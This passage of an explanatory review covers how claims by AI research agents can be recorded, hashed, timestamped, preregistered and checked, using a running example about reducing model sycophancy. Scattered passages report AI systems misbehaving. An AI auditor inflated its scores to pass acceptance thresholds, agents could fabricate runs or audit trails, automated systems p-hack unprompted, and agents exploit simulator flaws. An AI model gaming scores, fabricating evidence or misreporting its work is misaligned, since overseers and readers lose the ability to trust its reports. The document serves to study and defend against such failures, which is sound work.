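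The third test asked agents to improve on existing solutions to five programming and machine learning problems. Knowing what had failed before gave the agent with the artifact a faster start on all five, but it finished ahead on three and behind on two. On one of the two it lost, it kept to a design recommended in the record, while the other agent found a better idea that wasn't there. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the artifact won both of those problems. Newer and stronger models may therefore gain less from a record of past failures, or need some freedom to ignore it. The failures are also useful to a stranger who only wants to check a claim, because they show how many attempts came before the one in the abstract.

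Liu and colleagues also built an AI auditor that looks for weaknesses in an artifact. They planted five errors in each of 23 artifacts, and the auditor caught 95 of the 115. It found every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment and every claim with an exaggerated scope, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its overall score up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. Liu and colleagues recommend letting the model list the problems and using a fixed rule to compute the verdict.

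### The record for claim C

In August 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed a running record from which someone could build an Agent-Native Research Artifact, a package for the end of a project. They argue that the unit of audit should be the individual artifact, meaning any object the agent makes that matters to the science, such as a dataset, a draft, a figure or a claim. Each version of an artifact has its own identifier, time, and hash or reference. Separate entries describe how one artifact led to another, what evidence supports a claim, who or what evaluated it, and when a person intervened.

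Separating these relations matters because a sentence can derive from an earlier draft without any support from the data. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a draft gives a result as 87.4 while the results table contains 84.7. The record connects the claim to the table, and a checking program attaches a failed verdict, along with both numbers and the program's version. If someone corrects the claim later, the old version and verdict remain. Every final claim must have a link to evidence, a failed check, or a label marking it as unsupported. If a team must hide private data, the record must still show that the data exist, since otherwise nobody could distinguish private evidence from missing evidence.

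Under these rules, with a few fields from the other formats, the record for C might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C, version 1: method M lowers model X's sycophancy rate on benchmark B from 40% to 25% |
| Scope | One checkpoint of X and one version of B |
| Made by | Research agent (version and underlying model), on behalf of a named team, with date and time |
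| Inputs | Versions and hashes of the dataset, code and checkpoint; source and licence of the dataset |
| Baseline | One evaluation of the checkpoint before training: 40% |
| Runs | Three, with random seeds 1, 2 and 3: 23%, 25% and 27% |
| Evidence for the figures | The cells in the results files that hold the four rates, and the rule that 25% is the average of the last three |
| Evidence for the meaning | A passage in a published paper, which supports treating B as a sign of sycophancy in ordinary use |
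| Contrary evidence | The searches the agent made for it, and what it found |
| Abandoned attempts | Two other settings of M, with their results |
| Checks so far | A script (with its version) confirmed the average; nobody has replicated the result |
| What would count against it | Further runs with new seeds that show little or no fall |
| Check again if | B changes, the developer replaces X, or the journal retracts the paper |
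| Status | Current |

A stranger can learn a lot from this record before running any code. The three rates are close, which is reassuring, but all three runs started from the same checkpoint, so they are weak evidence about other versions of X. The agent measured the baseline only once. It also tried two other settings of M, and if it chose the one that scored best on B, the 25% is probably slightly too favorable.

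The paper has its own row because it supports a different statement from the results files. A single list of sources would not show which source supports which statement.

D's record would be much shorter. It would list version 1 of C under evidence and nothing under runs. It would also include the assumption that what works on X will work on a larger model. The link between C and D belongs in D's record because D didn't exist when the agent wrote C's record.

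Yin and colleagues haven't tested their scheme on reviewers. They say it will be useful only if it reduces the work of review and doesn't become one more file that reviewers ignore. They also leave open how finely each field should divide its work into artifacts. For example, the three runs behind C could be recorded as one entry or three, but a stranger needs three to see the spread.

### Could the whole trail be false?

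An agent that can write a plausible paper can presumably write a plausible record too. The table for C would look just as orderly if the agent had made up the third run. An auditor like Liu and colleagues' probably wouldn't notice, because it runs no code and consults nothing outside the artifact. The fabricated claims it caught were easy to catch because they pointed to experiments that weren't in the folder.

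*Hearsay* (2026) tests this problem when the fault lies with the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and writes the log. The experimenters altered a harness called aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness protected its record with a chain of hashes, which can reveal later changes, but these entries were false from the start, and the record contained nothing a reader could check them against.

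A record can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with models from other companies. When a model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, the experimenters found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. They could identify these only because a separate system had also recorded each run.

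A second account from outside the agent's control is therefore the best protection against a false trail, even with the blind spots and overhead that ExecWeave's tests revealed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder of this kind, states that users still have to trust the path by which it captures events. Such a recorder also captures only what the agent did. For C, it could confirm that three training runs took place and that each wrote the results file in the package, but not that the code measured sycophancy correctly.

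That requires somebody to read the code or rerun it. Liu and colleagues' format makes a rerun harder to fake by keeping the results in a separate layer. The checking agent receives the method and code but not the reported numbers, so it can't just copy the 25%.

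## What does hashing a record prove?

A hash can expose an edit to the record of an experiment, but only if somebody saved the hash before the edit and kept it where the editor couldn't change it too. Rerunning the experiment can't show whether somebody has edited the record of the original runs. Suppose the third run behind claim C, the invented finding that method M reduces sycophancy, really scored 36%, so that the three runs averaged 28%. Anyone who wanted the average to be 25% could change that score to 27% in the results file, and the file would look as genuine as before.

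### Naming files by their hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. One of the most common, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The two strings look unrelated, although the inputs differ only in whether the first letter is capitalized.

With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that a file has not changed. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash either, unless its contents are predictable. For example, a file that contains only a whole-number percentage is easy to recover, because anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches.

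A team can therefore use a file's hash as its name. If C's record refers to the results file by its hash, changing the 36 to a 27 produces a file that no longer matches the hash in the record. C's record also has a hash, which depends on every hash listed in it, and claim D can cite C by that hash. If an editor changes the results and updates C's record to match, D's citation will no longer match C's record. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, links files in much the same way.

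Someone who controls the results, C, and D can still rewrite all three and compute new hashes, so at least one hash has to be kept where that person can't change it.

### Proving that one record is among many

A laboratory whose agents make thousands of claims a day can use a Merkle tree to combine the claims' hashes into a single hash, and send only that one elsewhere. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses the same structure for public logs of website certificates.

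Software can reduce eight records, of which C's is number 6, to a single hash called the root. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing and hashing leaves two, and repeating it again leaves the root. Changing any of the eight records changes the root.

To check that C's record is in the tree, a stranger needs the record, the root and three other hashes:

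| Step | Hash the stranger has | Hash the laboratory supplies | Hash of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 6 | Record 5 | Records 5–6 |
| 2 | Records 5–6 | Records 7–8 | Records 5–8 |
| 3 | Records 5–8 | Records 1–4 | All eight records |

If the last hash equals the root, C's record was in the tree. The stranger never sees the other seven records. Each doubling of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree of a million records needs 20 hashes, because 2 to the 20th power is just over a million. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take 640 bytes.

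The tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log held four records, and the log now holds eight. The reader hashes the saved root together with the hash of records 5–8. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

### Secrets, signatures and dates

A team that needs to commit to a file now and reveal it later can publish a hash of the file combined with a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret. The salt prevents anyone from identifying a short or predictable file by hashing guesses. When the team releases the file and the salt, anyone can check them against the hash. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), a test of AI agents that run simulated greenhouses, used salted hashes to commit to the random seeds that generate its test sites. The seeds are still secret, so future agents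 can't train on those sites.

A commitment doesn't show how many others its maker has published. Someone could commit to ten different predictions and open only the one that came true.

A digital signature connects a file to a person or organisation. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, though that person might have stolen the key or signed something false.

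Signatures can also become unreliable over time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that the companies haven't said which algorithms are weak and that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of certificate authority key in March 2027. A team that wants its records to last should sign them again with a newer method while the old signatures are still good.

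To prove when a record existed, a team needs a time source run by someone else. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a system in which the team sends a hash to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. It never receives the file, and it must leave the requester's identity out of the timestamp.

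The timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain time, but not who made it or how old it already was. A team can't backdate a file, but it can wait until August to timestamp one from July. A timestamp can also help verify an old signature after its owner revokes the key, by showing that the signature existed before the revocation.

An agent may work too fast for timestamps to prove that it committed to a plan before the data existed. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its timestamps, two timestamps show which file came first only if they differ by more than their combined margins of error. If each is accurate to one second, an agent that writes a plan and gets a result within two seconds can't prove which came first.

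### Public logs

A public log combines most of these tools. Certificate Transparency began as a way to catch certificate authorities that issue a website's certificate to the wrong party. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, but the logs don't prevent such mistakes. Laurie and colleagues' version is still an experimental protocol. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

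Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea to signed statements about software and other products. Their design is known as SCITT and comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. For C, it would work like this:

1. The team signs a statement that contains C's record or its hash.
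2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies the log's published rules.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt with a proof of inclusion, such as the three hashes above.
4. A reader checks the receipt, without having to contact the operator.

If the team later finds a mistake in C, it registers a new statement about C, and the old one stays in the log. Microsoft offers such a service and states in its documentation that registration prevents deletion or later changes. It is safer to assume only that outsiders can detect changes to the log if they have kept an old root or receipt. Birkholz and colleagues allow an operator whose key has been stolen to roll the log back to a point before the theft.

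### Signed builds and signed pictures

These tools protect a record only once somebody has hashed it, so it can still be altered before then. Software companies face a similar problem, because an attacker can tamper with a program while it is being built from source code. To guard against this, they can have the build system write and sign a statement of what it built and from which source. In-toto provides a framework for such statements, and SLSA sets security levels for producing them. Level 1 of SLSA's build track requires a build record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the code it is building.

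SLSA cites an attack on the software company Codecov, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for customers to download. A signed build record would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build. The SolarWinds attacker was inside the build system, which is why SLSA's higher levels concentrate on protecting that system.

A training run is a kind of build, since it turns a dataset, code and a starting checkpoint into a new checkpoint. If the computing platform signed the record of each run, the agent behind C couldn't invent a third run without breaking into the platform. The agent could still run bad code, and SLSA doesn't assess whether code is good or its producer honest. A program's SLSA level is also independent of the levels of the components it uses, so a recommendation like D could have a perfect record and still depend on an unrecorded experiment.

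An industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed credentials for pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program attaches a statement of where the file came from and how it has been edited, together with a hash of the content. In research, for example, a microscope could sign each photograph, and the editing software could record that somebody cropped it or raised the contrast.

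C2PA credentials are much less useful for checking the claim in the caption. In the dispute over the A-Lab, signed X-ray patterns would have confirmed which instrument recorded them, but the chemists were arguing about which compounds the patterns showed. Many ordinary programs strip the credentials from a file, so missing credentials are not evidence that a file is fake. The standard calls part of its signed record a "claim", but validating that part does not verify a scientific claim.

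### Two papers that admit the gaps

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four studies of how much the software around a language model can improve its scores. They froze a plan for each study and published the plans with their hashes. As they acknowledge, readers can use the hashes to check that a published plan is the file they froze, but not when they froze it. They give the first freeze time as 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but only their private repository records the freeze times of the first three plans. They registered the fourth plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, which recorded the time independently.

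In their plan for the fourth study, Xu and Chen promised to commit a list of hashes, covering the text of every request to the models, before a certain stage of testing. The software saved each list as it ran, but they committed none of them in advance. After the results were in, a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that under the plan's own rules this meant every result could count only as descriptive. Xu and Chen accepted the finding and withdrew the labels under which 5 of 12 claims had met their criteria, although none of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed. Readers can't tell a harmless omission from a convenient one, and the hashes were supposed to spare them from guessing, so the downgrade seems reasonable even though the missed step probably did no damage.

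Ding and Feng were stricter about their software. Their greenhouse study would not start unless 167 files matched the hashes they had locked beforehand, and they locked the analysis code before any score existed. But they left the preregistration documents out of the lock and recorded their hashes afterward, from a version of the project uploaded before the run. This leaves a smaller gap than a private repository would if the hosting service, or anyone else, can confirm the upload date. The date Git stores with that version is weak evidence because it comes from the user's own computer.

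A matching hash is little evidence that code is correct, as the same study shows. After the first part of the run, Ding and Feng discovered that their code had been passing settings in the wrong order to a prediction tool and to the numerical method they were comparing with the AI agents. The files still matched their hashes because the frozen code already contained the error. After the correction, the numerical method's lead over one of the agents grew from 1.43 to 3.99 euros per square metre and became statistically significant. The detailed records did make the repair easier, because Ding and Feng could replay the affected conversations, check each outgoing message byte for byte, and continue from the point where the agent had first received a bad prediction.

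Hashing a record doesn't prove that no other records were left out. Birkholz and colleagues warn that people can register some of their statements and hold back the rest. The agent behind C could train the model ten times and register only the three best runs, and every hash, signature and receipt would be valid. A platform that logs each run when it starts would make the other seven harder to hide.

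Anthropic discloses a similar limit in its public ledger of software vulnerabilities. Each entry is a hash of one finding's details, which lets the company show later what it knew without helping attackers now. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. To establish when a finding existed, an outsider should rely on the date someone outside Anthropic first saw the hash.

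### Who should hold the outside copy?

The copy is useful only if its holder can resist the person who might want to change the record. A log run by the team's own company can protect against a careless agent or a dishonest employee, but it protects only weakly against the company itself. A registry, a journal or a timestamping authority offers better protection because it has little reason to care whether M works.

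An outside operator can cheat too, by showing different people different versions of the log, each consistent on its own. Laurie and colleagues point this out and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Readers can detect the differing versions by comparing the roots they have received. The SCITT design also lets a team register the same statement with several independent logs, so that one dishonest or bankrupt operator can't rewrite the history alone.

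Most research teams could sensibly combine each day's records in a Merkle tree, get an outside timestamp for the root, and register the root with two logs run by different organisations. The work involved barely depends on how many claims the agents make. Somebody also has to keep the files, since a hash can identify a lost dataset but can't restore it.

### What if the data must be deleted?

An append-only log is a bad place for anything that someone may later have to remove. Suppose the dataset behind C includes conversations with real people, and one of them asks the team to delete theirs. European data protection law often gives that person a right to erasure. If the conversation itself is in a public log, the team can't comply without breaking the log, and readers may already have copies.

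The remedy is to put only a hash in the log and keep the data in ordinary storage. Birkholz and colleagues allow this for statements that are too large or too sensitive to send to a log. In the tree of eight records, the laboratory could then delete the text of record 5 and still prove that record 6 was included, because the proof needs record 5's hash, not its text.

The hash should have a salt, and the team should delete the salt along with the data. Otherwise, anyone could test guesses about a short entry, such as a name or a phone number, after the original is deleted. Encrypting the data and later destroying the key is riskier if the encrypted text is public, since somebody could keep a copy until the encryption can be broken. Even in a log of hashes, the timing and order of entries can reveal when a team built and uploaded its files.

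Deleting the conversations also means that nobody can check the parts of C that depended on them, so the team should add an entry that explains who deleted what, when and why, and which claims relied on it. For hazardous data, such as a procedure for making a toxin, it may be better for a secure institution to hold a sealed copy. An authorised inspector could then use the hash in the log to confirm that the sealed file is the one the agent used.

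## Can an experiment be preregistered when it takes minutes to run?

Researchers can preregister an experiment that takes only minutes, but the date on their plan proves little if they could have run the experiment first. Preregistration means committing to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data exist, in a form other people can check. If a team timestamps a plan in January and recruits its first patient in March, readers can be fairly sure the plan came first. But a research agent could run an experiment, see what worked, and timestamp a matching plan the same morning.

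### What preregistration was meant to fix

Medicine adopted registration well before psychology did. A clinical trial can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else, so a team that picks its main outcome after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that improved. The US National Library of Medicine launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, and it is now the largest trial registry in the world, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022). Teams that register a trial there must name its main outcome in advance.

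*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them found that the treatment improved the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 found such an improvement. Other changes around 2000 could have contributed to the drop, including a fall in the number of promising new heart drugs. More persuasive evidence for the effect of registration comes from the 12 later trials that found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, all 12 could have reported a success.

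In psychology, the worry was p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. A researcher can do this without dishonest intent, by making a series of reasonable choices about which participants to exclude or which test to use. In 2015 a large collaboration published its attempts to repeat earlier psychology studies. Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large.

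The best evidence that preregistration helps comes from Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 Registered Reports were negative, against 4% in 152 ordinary articles. *Registered reports* examines experiments on extrasensory perception and moving objects with the mind. If nobody has such powers, about 5% of the tests should be significant by chance. The share of significant tests was 8.4% in the registered papers, which is compatible with chance given the small sample, and 28.4% in the unregistered papers.

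Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's review, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro nevertheless cites the paper as evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results.

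One possible reason is that researchers don't keep to their plans. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a check of clinical trials which found that only 13% reported outcomes completely consistent with what they had registered. A plan is of little use unless somebody compares it with the paper, but agents could at least do that with little effort.

### What changes when runs are cheap

Suppose an agent tests 20 ways to reduce sycophancy, none of which has any effect, and counts a result as significant at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. For k tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95^k. At ten minutes per test, an agent can run 150 tests on one machine in 25 hours, which raises the chance to over 99.9%.

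In practice, variations on an experiment usually share data, so they aren't independent, and the chance of a false positive rises more slowly than it would if they were. A bigger problem is that readers rarely know k. If they knew that the agent had run 150 tests, they could ask for stronger evidence, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 150. If a paper describes only the successful test, they have no reason to ask for stronger evidence.

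Vaccaro argues that experiments on language models combine two risks that other fields mostly face separately. Psychologists have many choices to make, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many they can try. Machine learning researchers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but the test questions and scoring rules are usually fixed. A researcher studying how a language model behaves can change the prompt, the model, the temperature or the rule for handling refusals and see the new result within seconds.

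To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

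Some of that spread may reflect real differences between models or questions, so it overstates how much a researcher could change a result through arbitrary choices. Still, the simulation shows that a researcher could easily mislead readers by picking one favourable model from each of the three families and reporting that anchoring appears consistently across them, which would look like a robustness check.

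*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites studies which found that automated research systems often p-hack without being asked to. Ding and colleagues report in their survey that current systems leave much of their experimental design unaudited, including whether a test is large enough to detect the effect it is testing for.

Even careful researchers can lose track of the order of events when everything happens in one day. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) discloses the timing of one of its experiments, run on 12 August 2026. The first plan dates from 16:21. By 17:40, the researchers had committed a different success criterion, suggested by three trial runs, but had not started the other 17 runs. They formally sealed the new criterion at 21:47, after reading the table of results. This is fairly harmless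 because they had already committed the criterion at 17:40, but anyone who looked only at the seal would get the order wrong.

### What the plan should contain

Vaccaro's answer is a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. The table applies the template's main fields to a new test of claim C, the hypothetical finding that method M makes model X less sycophantic on benchmark B.

| What the plan specifies | Example for claim C |
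|---|---|
| Model and settings | The hash of the checkpoint, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer |
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, word for word |
| Pilot work | Every prompt, model and setting of M that the agent has already tried |
| Main outcome | The sycophancy rate on B, and the smallest fall that would count as success |
| Unusable answers | How to score refusals, and how many times to retry a failed request |
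| Robustness checks | Every other version the agent will test, with a promise to report them all |
| Later decisions | A rule such as "if the baseline is below 10%, use the harder questions" |

The row on pilot work is probably the most useful for research agents. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is legitimate, but a reader who knows about the other fourteen will be more cautious about the result. An agent's log can list those attempts automatically, whereas a person has to remember them.

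The template also asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that this doesn't guarantee honesty but hopes that it will make lying riskier. This weakness lends support to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make a plan more necessary, because they remove the friction that used to limit p-hacking. Vaccaro is right that a plan is needed, but a signed promise doesn't restore that friction. A convincing plan has to commit the agent to something it could not have tried beforehand.

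### Locking the software to the plan

The simplest safeguard is a program that won't start the experiment without the registered plan. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared ways of getting language models to write software tests. The program that ran the experiments first checked that the plan on the computer matched the latest version committed to the project's repository, byte for byte, so no experiment could start while the plan had uncommitted edits.

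This works well against carelessness, because an agent can't drift from the plan over a long project without leaving a trace. Otterson logged ten numbered amendments, plus one to the prompts, with reasons for each. When one part of the experiment kept crashing, Otterson committed before the fifth attempt to recording it as missing if that attempt also failed, which it did.

The check gives weak protection against a secret first run, because whoever controls the computer can copy the code, delete the check, and experiment privately before committing anything. For a second experiment, Otterson published the plan before writing the program to carry it out. That makes a secret run less likely, but readers still have to trust that no private version of the program existed. The public record was also in Otterson's own repository, which is less independent than a registry.

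### Using random numbers that don't exist yet

A stronger method makes the experiment depend on random numbers that nobody can know when the plan is registered. A public randomness beacon can supply them by publishing a new, unpredictable number at fixed times. One beacon, drand, publishes every 30 seconds.

*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used drand in a study of world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The plan gave a rule for choosing a future drand number. The Open Science Framework recorded the registration at 06:27:24 UTC on 6 November 2026, and the rule selected the number due at 06:29:00. The software hashed that number together with the plan's hash and derived every random seed in the main experiment from the result. Nobody could have generated the same data beforehand, and changing the plan would have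 changed the seeds.

The method addresses the problem of 150 tests. An agent can still run the experiment on other seeds first and choose its best result, but if that result was a fluke, it has only a 5% chance of being significant again on the new seeds. A real effect should usually be significant again if the experiment is large enough.

Fixed seeds also make it safer to repair a broken run. Two of Xu and colleagues' checks stopped the experiment, one because of a bug in the access log and one because of a rounding limit that was too strict. Each time, they published an explanation before resuming with the same seeds, so restarting couldn't give them more favorable random numbers. All 84 units of data they compared were identical across the runs.

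A beacon can also assign treatments. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) assigned the two versions of a document using a number from the US standards institute NIST, due two hours after the researchers fixed the choice. Their procedure verified NIST's digital signature before using the number. Xu and colleagues' software checked only that drand's signature had the right format, though anyone can still verify the signature from the saved record.

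Private seeds offer less protection. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes two studies that committed to secret seeds in advance and revealed them afterwards. This shows that the experimenters didn't change the seeds partway through, but they knew the seeds from the start, so they could in principle have tried several and committed to the best.

Beacons have two limits. First, new seeds can't expose an error that affects every run, such as code that counts refusals as honest answers. Second, an agent could register the same plan 20 times and draw 20 sets of seeds, which brings the chance of a false positive back to 64%. Registries therefore have to make abandoned plans visible. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public.

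### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a plan and running it on the first suitable language model released afterwards. They are concerned with research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. A researcher can adjust the prompt until today's model gives the desired answer, but the same prompt may not produce that answer on a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan has to define eligible models precisely enough that an outsider could apply the rule to any new release.

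Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. In the first, models had to say which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Presumably none were, because public chatbots weren't yet available. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day in each pair was lower in calories. The second day should be lower about half the time. The researchers counted a result as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

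| Test | Hacks on one model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Their own preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The plan for the preregistered run was registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Choosing the prompt strategically didn't help much, since at least 60% of hacks still failed. The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects.

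The food-diary result is weaker than it looks, because a run needed to reach only 53% to count as a hack. A coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only 2 of the 44 hacks reached it. The share of hacks that carried over to the next model was 27%, close to the 24% of all valid runs that reached 53%. So most of these hacks were probably random variation, which would also have disappeared with new data. The peer-review task is better evidence that models respond to prompts differently, but 23 cases is a small sample.

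Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations. Thomas and colleagues therefore argue that the protection comes from committing to one combination in advance, and that waiting for a better model wouldn't be enough.

The method requires a delay. On a random day during the study, the median wait for the next eligible model was 10.3 days, which is short for a person but very long for an agent whose experiment takes ten minutes. The method also doesn't suit every claim. Claim C, for example, is about model X, so testing M on X's successor would answer a different question. And a company's own agents might have access to its next model before the public does, so in that case the company should choose a model made by someone else.

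### A plan that its own software broke

Even a detailed plan can fail in execution. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained 60 small systems, each made of four linked calls to a language model. The aim was to test whether a system learns more general skills when each part sees only its own share of the information. Marincat deposited the plan and analysis code with an outside archive and promised not to run the main evaluation until all 60 systems had finished training.

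The software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 main evaluations took place before the last system finished, and Marincat saw summaries of the results. A consistency check then failed because a file listed 1,224 test cases instead of 2,448. Marincat corrected the number after seeing outcomes but before running the program that gave the final verdict. Some records of the checks on the rented computers were also missing.

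The main finding probably still holds. The correction follows from the number of test phrasings in the plan, and that number did not affect any score. The effect was also large. The plan required a difference of at least 20 percentage points in at least 11 of 12 matched comparisons, and the smallest of the 12 differences was 39 points. But readers have to take Marincat's word that nobody made other decisions in response to the early results, and the embargo was meant to make such trust unnecessary. A check like Otterson's could have prevented the problem by blocking the evaluation program until all 60 trained systems existed.

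### Does a plan get in the way of discovery?

Vaccaro argues that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and then confirm the interesting ones in a separate study. This responds to the common objection that preregistration discourages exploration, when many interesting findings about language models began as surprises. The response is stronger for agents than for people, because an agent may be able to repeat a study in ten minutes, while a psychologist may need another year and another grant. Quick, inexpensive experiments make p-hacking easier, but they also remove the best excuse for skipping the confirmatory study.

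Registering every run would still be wasteful, because most of an agent's runs are attempts to get code working or to rule out bad ideas, and nobody will rely on them. A reasonable rule is to require a registered confirmation before another project builds on a claim. For C, that would mean requiring one before any agent recommends M for a larger model.

A more serious objection is that a registered plan can be a bad one. Otterson's first experiment compared how well two models from different companies found gaps in software tests. An early analysis found a difference with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. But the software had been cutting off long replies without reporting it, and one model wrote longer replies than the other. After Otterson fixed the problem and reran the affected parts, the difference was no longer significant.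 The locked plan did not prevent this error, which was caught in a review of the finished analysis.

Registration does make a bad plan harder to hide. Xu and colleagues' first registered analysis failed on cells already known to respond to light, which showed their statistic was faulty. They reported the failure, registered a revised statistic before obtaining new data, and found the expected effect.

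It would be better to find such faults before the experiment, as Registered Reports try to do. *Practical routes to preregistration* notes that more than 300 journals now offer the format, but their reviewers can't keep up with agents that finish several experiments a day. AI reviewers could plausibly replace them for routine work. Marincat had a separate AI model criticise the plan and didn't begin training until that model approved it. An AI reviewer of Otterson's experiment noticed that each method had started from a different set of tests, so luck in the starting set could explain some of the difference between the methods. That flaw was visible in the original plan, but the review came after Otterson had run the experiment and drafted the paper.

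## Can someone else obtain or check the result?

Other people can usually check an agent's result in some way, but the methods differ in what they require and establish. An outsider checking claim C, the hypothetical finding that method M makes model X less sycophantic, could try four methods.

| Check | What the team must save | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical replay | Code, data, checkpoint, seeds, software versions, type of hardware, and every response from outside | These inputs and this code really do produce these files |
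| Rerun with new seeds | Code, data, checkpoint and settings | The result wasn't a lucky draw |
| Replication with new data | A description of the method exact enough to follow, and what counts as success | The finding holds beyond the original data |
| Audit of the stored trace, without a rerun | Logs, code, raw outputs, and links from each claim to its evidence | The claim matches what the agent recorded doing |

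A replay of C must reproduce the results files bit for bit, so comparing hashes shows whether it succeeded. A successful replay would be good evidence that nobody invented the third run, but it would not show whether M works with any other seed.

C's three runs gave 23%, 25% and 27%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If such results follow a bell curve, a fourth run with a new seed should fall within 4.30 × 2 × √(1 + 1/3) points of the average about 95% of the time, or between roughly 15% and 35%. The range is wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A new run at 33% would be compatible with C, but 39% would be hard to explain.

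Replicating C on fresh questions might take an afternoon, but replicating a claim about a drug can take years of clinical trials. Tomašev and colleagues recommend old data and simulations for filtering out weak hypotheses, but not as replacements for experiments. Old data can show a correlation without showing its cause, and agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem.

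Auditing the trace is often the check that takes the fewest resources, and it may be the only one possible if the model or the data no longer exists. It can also catch mistakes that the other checks repeat. For example, an auditor who reads C's code might notice that it counts refusals as honest answers.

### Why an agent may not repeat itself

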